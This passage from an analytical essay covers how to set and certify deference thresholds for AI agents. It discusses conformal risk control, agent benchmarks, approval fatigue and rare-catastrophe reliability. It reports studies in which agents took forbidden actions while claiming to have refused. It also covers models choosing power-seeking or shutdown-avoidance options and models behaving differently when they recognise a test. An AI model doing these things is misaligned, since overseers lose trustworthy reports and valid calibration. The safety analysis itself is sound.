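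Choosing randomly between the baseline and the unconstrained agent would have solved 13.5% and 15.0% of tasks at the same violation rates, slightly less than the method did. Mixing the 5% setting with the unconstrained agent would have solved 15.7% at a violation rate of 9.7%, so the 10% setting is slightly behind the Pareto front. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The feedback rule sets the agent's position on the trade-off curve, but the curve's shape depends on how well the overseers can tell violations from acceptable work.

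### What the area under the curve measures

Papers often reduce a risk–coverage curve to the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Franc and colleagues describe this as the expected quality of a classifier with coverage chosen uniformly at random. A hypothetical office that needs 80% coverage, rather than a random level, could choose between two scores.

| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
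|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk with score A | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 1.06% |
| Selective risk with score B | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.40% |

Score A has the smaller area, but at 80% coverage it lets through half as many errors again as score B.

The area also depends heavily on a few confident errors. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that the area is an average loss in which each case has the weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with lower confidence. An error of median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one in the top thousandth has a weight of at least 6.9. They also show that finite-sample estimates of the area are generally biased, though the bias disappears as the sample grows.

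Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this weighting is excessive. As a result, improving a classifier or its ranking does not always improve the area. They propose averaging marginal risk instead. An error more confident than 90% of cases is accepted at 90% of coverage levels, so its weight is 0.9, and no error can weigh more than 1. The new measure substantially changed the rankings of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

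A weight based on confidence cannot replace one based on severity, and both areas still average over thresholds the office will never use. Traub and colleagues recommend their measure for developing and comparing methods. For a system with a fixed threshold, they consider selective risk at that threshold informative.

### Three ways to choose the point

The operator can set a penalty for errors, cap the risk or cap the number of questions the agent asks. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls a cap on selective risk "bounded improvement" and a minimum coverage, which caps the questions, "bounded abstention". A penalty determines the operating point through the slope of the curve, as in Chow's rule.

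At the office, treating one error as being as bad as 50 handovers, capping marginal risk at 1% and limiting handovers to 2,000 all lead to a threshold of 0.30. Suppose the work then gets harder and the number of wrong proposals quadruples at every threshold. When the office measures the curve again, the three rules no longer all lead to the same threshold.

| Rule | New threshold | Handed over | Marginal risk |
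|---|---|---|---|
| An error costs 50 handovers | 0.10 | 5,000 | 1.2% |
| Marginal risk of at most 1% | 0.02 | 9,000 | 0.5% |
| At most 2,000 handovers | 0.30 | 2,000 | 3.2% |

Under the risk cap, the clerk has to handle nearly everything, while the cap on questions allows the risk to quadruple. Using a price balances risk against handovers, but only if someone can state the price. An office with one clerk may have to cap questions, since 9,000 handovers would pile up unread.

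### When the best-looking point is a lucky one

Picking from a measured front favours settings that did well by luck, just as a search over thresholds does. Suppose an office tries 20 combinations of model, prompt and threshold on separate samples, and all 20 are slightly too risky. If each has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If one passes, the office would deploy it as certified at 95% confidence, even though it is too risky.

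The usual correction divides δ by the number of settings, so each of the 20 has to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. For a 1% target, this raises the minimum number of error-free cases from 299 to 597, and 1,000 settings would raise it only to 986. The office could also use one part of its data to choose a setting and a separate part to certify it. The certificate then covers a single setting, so 299 error-free cases are enough however many settings the office tried.

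Changing the target after seeing the front is also selection. As Yu and Liu point out, earlier guarantees on selective risk hold for one target fixed in advance. An operator who wants to see the front before choosing a target can divide δ equally among the settings and compute an upper bound on the risk of each. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds hold at once, so the operator can plot them instead of the observed rates and pick any point for any reason. *Learn then Test* similarly lets the operator choose any of the thresholds that pass at one target.

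### An agent that operates a phone

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) draws a front with three measures for agents that tap, type and swipe in phone apps. A trained model scores the risk of each proposed action, given the screen and the user's original goal. It treats text on the screen as evidence and never as an instruction, which makes it harder for a malicious message to redirect the agent. When an action scores above a threshold set by conformal risk control, another model generates an explanation of the danger and selects a response, which is to ask the user, make the agent reconsider, or stop.

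The tests included 150 harmful tasks in 29 apps. In the table, "handled correctly" is the paper's goal achievement rate, which measures whether the system intervened correctly on the task as a whole.

| System | Harm rate | Handled correctly | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 37.5% | 0.8% |
| AutoGLM | 3.6% | 44.4% | 1.6% |
| AutoGLM with a model as critic | 4.3% | 46.5% | 3.9% |
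| UI-TARS-1.5 | 5.7% | 54.6% | 7.7% |
| AutoGLM with hand-written rules | 24.4% | 47.5% | 46.2% |
| CORA | 4.4% | 79.8% | 19.2% |

CORA dominates only the hand-written rules, because all the other systems make needless interventions less often. AutoGLM, the agent that CORA wraps in a later test, did slightly less harm without any safeguard than CORA did. CORA's advantage is that it handles many more tasks correctly, and a user has to decide whether that is worth the interruptions.

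Feng and colleagues then added 150 harmless tasks, on which CORA intervened needlessly only 0.42% of the time. Adding these tasks halved every harm rate, because harmless tasks cannot contribute harm. The combined figures for the agents without a safeguard exactly match what a perfect score on every harmless task would give, so they add little to the comparison.

On another benchmark, MobileRisk, CORA caught 76% of the unsafe cases but flagged 54% of the safe ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of flagged cases that were unsafe, was 66%, against 19% for the critic. The published rates imply that half of the cases used to score CORA were unsafe, compared with only about 5% of those used to score the critic. F1 rises with the share of unsafe cases, so the two scores are not comparable.

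The paper's loss is zero for every rejected action, so a target of 1% limits marginal risk, which is the share of all proposed actions that are both carried out and harmful. The paper describes the target as a limit on the share of harmful actions among those the agent takes by itself, but that share can reach 2% if the agent carries out half of its proposals.

Feng and colleagues also report that none of five fixed thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.9, matched the calibrated one. But an operator who happened to choose the calibrated value by hand would get the same results, because a threshold only selects a point on the trade-off curve. Improving the curve itself requires a better score. When the researchers had the scoring model judge the screen without the specific action, the trade-off got worse at every threshold they tried.

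### Equal scores from opposite operating points

An agent without an external threshold still has an operating point, set by its training. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured it with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing booking code, contradictory records or a tool that keeps failing. A model gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the unchanged task and refuses or asks on the changed one. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

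The best of 17 models scored 59.5%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. The top two models scored almost the same but had opposite tendencies.

| Model | Pairs correct | Passed when it should act | Passed when it should hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 76.5% | 79.0% |

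The choice between Opus and Gemini depends on how common traps are. If 100 of 10,000 tasks are traps, Opus falls for about 14 fewer of them than Gemini but fails about 1,390 more of the ordinary tasks. Opus is then the better choice only if falling for a trap is at least 100 times as bad as failing an ordinary task. If half the tasks were traps, as in the benchmark, falling for a trap would only have to be about as bad as failing an ordinary task. Newer models have since replaced both, but the same calculation works for any pair.

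Failures to hold back also differ in severity. In 17.8% of the trap runs, the agent stopped without telling the user why. In 19.7%, it went ahead as if nothing were wrong. In 2.6%, it took the critical action or delivered the forbidden result and also claimed to have refused. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The agents were no more careful when their actions would change something, although Chow's rule requires more caution where mistakes do more harm. They held back correctly in 58.5% of those tasks and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information.

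### When the mentor approves almost everything

Every curve so far assumes that asking the mentor is safe, but figures from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, cast doubt on that. By default, it used to ask before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). This can mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

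Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of requests. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they did read some of what they were asked to approve. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

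A careful reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

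Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety checks had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

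An inattentive mentor changes the best threshold. If the mentor stops a share q of the wrong proposals, asking about a proposal with error probability p saves p × q × C on average and costs c. Asking is therefore worthwhile only when

p > c/(q × C).

With C = 50 and c = 1, a q of 13.6% raises the threshold from 2% to 14.7%, because most questions about smaller risks would accomplish nothing.

At the office's threshold of 0.30, the clerk receives 220 wrong proposals a month. If the clerk stops 13.6% of them, 190 get through. The agent takes another 80 wrong actions without asking, so the total is 270, compared with 300 if it never asked. A stricter threshold can increase the total. If the clerk stops 17% of wrong proposals at 0.30 but only 5% at 0.10, after receiving more than twice as many requests, the total rises from about 263 to about 287.

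If the office counted every handover as harmless, its certificate would include none of this and would still give a marginal risk of 0.8% at 0.30. If the office instead counts the errors that the clerk approves, the loss can rise as the threshold gets stricter, so the ordinary proof of conformal risk control no longer applies. *Learn then Test* would still work, but the calibration data would have to include what the clerk did at each threshold, under the workload that threshold creates.

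Anthropic responded by letting the classifier decide most requests. The agent goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three requests in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

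## What a certified threshold can say about catastrophes (1993 onward)

An office can accept a marginal risk of 1% when most errors are misplaced calendar entries. Engineers of aircraft, trains and reactors have long had to deal with failures that should almost never happen, and in 1993 two papers argued that testing cannot establish such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the most frequently quoted requirement, which allows a civil airliner less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They do not consider this excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

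### How many clean tests a low failure rate takes

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a simple model in which every input has the same probability p of causing a failure. The chance of at least one failure in n inputs is then 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the chance of none is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a tester needs so many clean trials that a system with a rate of p would get through them at most 5% of the time:

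(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which requires n ≥ 3/p, approximately.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996, and statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. The average guarantee of conformal risk control takes about a million trials. The trials must be independent and represent real use.

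A low failure rate can still mean many failures if the agent acts often enough. The table is for a hypothetical service whose agents take ten million actions a day.

| Failure rate per action | Clean trials needed | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 a day |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 every 100 days |
| 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion | 1 every 27 years |

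The trials in the last row would take 82 years at the service's pace. In general, a tester needs about 300 × N failure-free trials to show that a deployment of N actions has at most a 1% chance of any failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees a system run for time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After one year without failure, the chance of another is therefore 50%, and it takes 99 such years to raise that chance to 99%. Someone with good reasons to trust the system beforehand needs less testing, but most of their confidence then has to come from those reasons. A developer's good record is a weak reason. If ten earlier products of the same process all met the requirement, and nothing else is known, the chance that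 the next one does is 11/12, or about 92%.

Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns because the frequent faults show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, a 3.6-fold increase in the average time between failures took almost 12 times as much testing. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. For the same reason, three million trials of one AI model without a failure are weak evidence about the model that replaces it a few months later.

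Agents have one advantage over flight software in testing, which is that a computer can replay an agent's recorded cases much faster than they arose. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a system that reads ten inputs a second, and is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, would take 1.1 million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the time falls to 1.3 years. But someone has to judge the results, and at three minutes each, three million actions would take one clerk about 80 working years. An automatic checker is faster, but any failure it misses counts as a clean trial.

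### What a positive risk target lets in

A threshold certified for a very low error rate can still permit catastrophes, because an error rate does not measure severity. Every permitted error could be a disaster, just as every one could fall in a single small group (the α/p bound). Weighting errors by the money lost helps only if the loss has a known maximum B, because without one no threshold can satisfy the conformal risk control rule.

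Suppose one action in a million loses £10 billion. This adds £10,000 to the average loss per action, but a calibration set of 999 cases has a 99.9% chance of containing no such action. If it contains none, any method that relies on those cases alone will choose the same threshold as it would if the danger did not exist.

Attackers can also exploit the score, because dangerous actions that look safe get through, like the forged invoice scored 0.01. An attacker who can send many invoices will search for ones that score low. The calibration cases represent these invoices poorly unless they include some selected in the same way.

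Many agents are also copies of one model, so they can fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of the inputs on average, and their failures coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. No such experiment covers copies of a single AI model, but their failures probably coincide even more often, since the copies share weights as well as hard inputs.

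Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a disastrous payment on any given day. If they fail independently, there will be about one disaster every ten days. If they always fail together because they fall for the same forged notice, 1,000 disastrous payments will go out at once about every 27 years on average. The average rate is the same, so both groups meet the same risk target.

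The second group is also easy to certify by mistake. It has a 90% chance of going three years without a failure, which would look like 1.1 million clean trials. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below 1 in 365,000, although the true rate is about 36 times that limit.

Asking several models to check each other has the same weakness. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote once a second, each wrong once in a million votes. If their errors are independent, the system fails with a probability of about one in 100 million per hour. If the errors are not independent, Butler and Finelli say the probability could be as high as about 1%. Testing cannot settle whether the errors are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no coincident failure,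 and anyone who then assumed independence would underestimate the rate of coincident failures by a factor of more than 300.

Overman and Bayati write that their calibrated method is "not as well-suited for extremely rare catastrophic events" and describe it as a complement to monitoring individual actions. In their coding test, about four patches with planted vulnerabilities out of 300 got through even at the strictest target, 1%.

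### Limiting the worst outcomes instead of the average

One response is to control a measure that depends on the worst cases. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) do this in *Conformal Risk Training* for the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst share q of outcomes. Two thresholds might both lead to an average loss of £1 per proposal, one through a £10 loss on every tenth proposal and the other through a £1,000 loss on every thousandth. Over the worst 1% of proposals, the average loss is £10 for the first and £100 for the second. A limit of £20 on that average would exclude only the second threshold, while a limit on the overall average would either allow both or exclude both.

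The method uses a known formula for the average of the worst share q. It is the lowest value, over all numbers t, of

t + (expected value of max(L − t, 0))/q,

where L is the loss. Yeh and colleagues choose t with separate data and replace each calibration loss by t + max(L − t, 0)/q. Because the tail average is the lowest value over all t, the expected value of the new losses can never be below it. Applying the ordinary conformal risk control rule to the new losses therefore keeps the tail average within the target as well.

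Certifying the average for the worst fraction q of proposals requires a larger calibration set, because the certifiability floor rises from B/(n + 1) to B/(q(n + 1)). With 999 cases and payments of up to £20,000, the lowest average the office can certify is £2,000 for its worst 1% of proposals, compared with £20 for all proposals.

For a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't, the new measure adds nothing to an ordinary risk target. If the catastrophe has a probability p smaller than q, the average over the worst fraction q of cases is p/q, so limiting that average to α is the same as setting an ordinary target of α × q. For example, limiting the average over the worst 1% of cases to 5% is the same as an ordinary target of 0.05%, which requires 1,999 clean cases. Yeh and colleagues also include the calibration step in the model's training, and report better average performance under the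 same guarantee in finding tumours and trading stored electricity. This makes the system more useful within its risk limit but does not reduce the number of clean cases required.

*Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) extends tail control to risk measures that give steadily more weight to worse outcomes. The method weights each calibration loss by its rank and gives the imaginary worst case the highest weight. In simulations, a vehicle using it avoided obstacles more safely than with an earlier method, and the computation took less time.

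The theory assumes that the true distribution of losses is known, but Eom and Ersal estimate it from a separate sample. If that sample contains no catastrophe, the estimate provides no information about how common catastrophes are. Both methods also require a known maximum loss and new cases that are exchangeable with the old ones. They are useful to an office worried about £1,000 mistakes that already appear in its records, but much less useful for losses it has never seen.

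### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A test that finds no failures can still contain information about future ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that a query produces a harmful response, even if the model usually refuses. A query that produces one once in 10,000 attempts will probably not do so in a single test, but it is more likely to do so eventually than a query that produces one once in a billion.

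1. Estimate the probability p of a harmful response for each test query, either by sampling many responses or from the probabilities that the model gives to particular words.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries, for example from the worst in 1,000 to the worst in 100,000.

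They tested this on Claude models from 2024, with queries about making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

Another test used multiple-choice questions in which the model could choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the instructions that set the model's role and forecast the highest probability the model would give to the bad choice. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, but 14 in the cases that matter most, where the bad choice had never been the more likely one in the test set.

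An office could apply the same idea to deference by estimating the probability that its agent pays each of 1,000 doctored invoices without asking, then using those estimates to forecast the highest such probability among 100,000 invoices. By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without a failure would alone show only that the average failure rate is below 0.3%.

Such a forecast is not a certificate, however, because it has no confidence parameter. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. They extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude and do not study shifts between test queries and real ones. Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolating software reliability also applies here, since an experiment can show that a model of failures is wrong within the range tested but cannot confirm the model far beyond that range.

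Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found such errors in practice. They used real prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

The line can fail badly when real use includes a rare kind of input that is missing from the test set. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimized against it. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, its highest scores come only from ordinary prompts, and no method of fitting the line can account for the attacks.

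Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, use the test set to forecast the worst scores in the deployment, and penalize the forecast's error. This training reduced the squared error on new tasks by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 in a simulated maze with traps. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2.

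A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In an early version of the password training, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. To prevent this, the main method blocks any training signal that would raise a risk score. The training also needs examples of the rare kind of input, so it can't help forecast an attack nobody has thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

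### Agents that recognize a test

Calibration and forecasting both assume that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The report is not about deference thresholds, but one can infer a problem for them. If an agent recognizes the calibration cases as tests and is more careful in them, those cases are not exchangeable with real ones.

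There is some evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which found that in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts, signals inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. cheema objects that the report gives almost no estimate of how large the effect is or whether it makes the model look safer. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a threshold for the effect.

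More tests of the same kind would not help, because even three million clean trials that the agent recognized as tests would be evidence only about its behaviour in tests. Reweighting would not help either, because the calibration set contains no cases that the agent believes to be real. The office could avoid this problem for common errors by calibrating on real proposals that its clerk checks afterwards. To measure the risk of catastrophes this way, it would have to let the agent take that risk.

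### Fixed approval rules for listed actions

The remaining option is to rely less on the threshold. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 each time a plant called on safety-critical software. Any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms. Civil aviation guidance instead prescribed good practice and documentation. It set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could show that a system met one.

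An office could follow the nuclear example by listing the actions that nobody can undo, such as payments to new accounts, and always requiring the clerk's approval for them. It could use a calibrated threshold for everything else. The forged invoice would then reach the clerk whatever its score, and the approval rule would still apply after a long clean record. Keeping the rule in place matters because, in the worst case, an agent that asks about an ever-smaller share of its decisions cannot avoid catastrophe.

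Fixed rules can also set the maximum loss that the statistical methods require. Suppose the bank blocks every transfer above £500 that the clerk has not approved. If the agent's other actions cannot cost more than £500, the lowest average loss that 999 calibration cases can certify falls from £20 to 50 pence per proposal. This rule limits the actual loss, whereas capping the recorded loss does not. The bank must also limit the total loss, since 1,000 copies of the agent that fail together could otherwise lose £500,000 at £500 each.

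The check should be simple, such as looking up whether the account number is in the firm's register. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions into separate, simple subsystems because these are easier to evaluate. If a language model decided which actions were irreversible, its error rate would also need to be certified.

How much the rule protects the office depends on the clerk. Suppose the office makes 100 payments to new accounts a month, and one in 1,000 would go to a thief who could ruin the firm. That is 1.2 attempts a year. A clerk who stops 99% of them lets one through about every 83 years. A clerk who stops only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that the testers of Claude Code refused, lets one through about every year. The clerk's errors may also coincide with the agent's, because an invoice good enough to deceive the agent may well deceive the clerk.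 Two barriers that each fail once in 10,000 times fail together once in 100 million times only if their failures are independent.

A list also covers only the routes to disaster that someone has thought of. If the agent may edit supplier records, a thief can ask it to change an existing supplier's bank details, and the next routine payment goes to the thief even though no one has opened a new account. The office can add such edits to the list, but each addition sends more requests to the clerk, who may start approving them without reading them.
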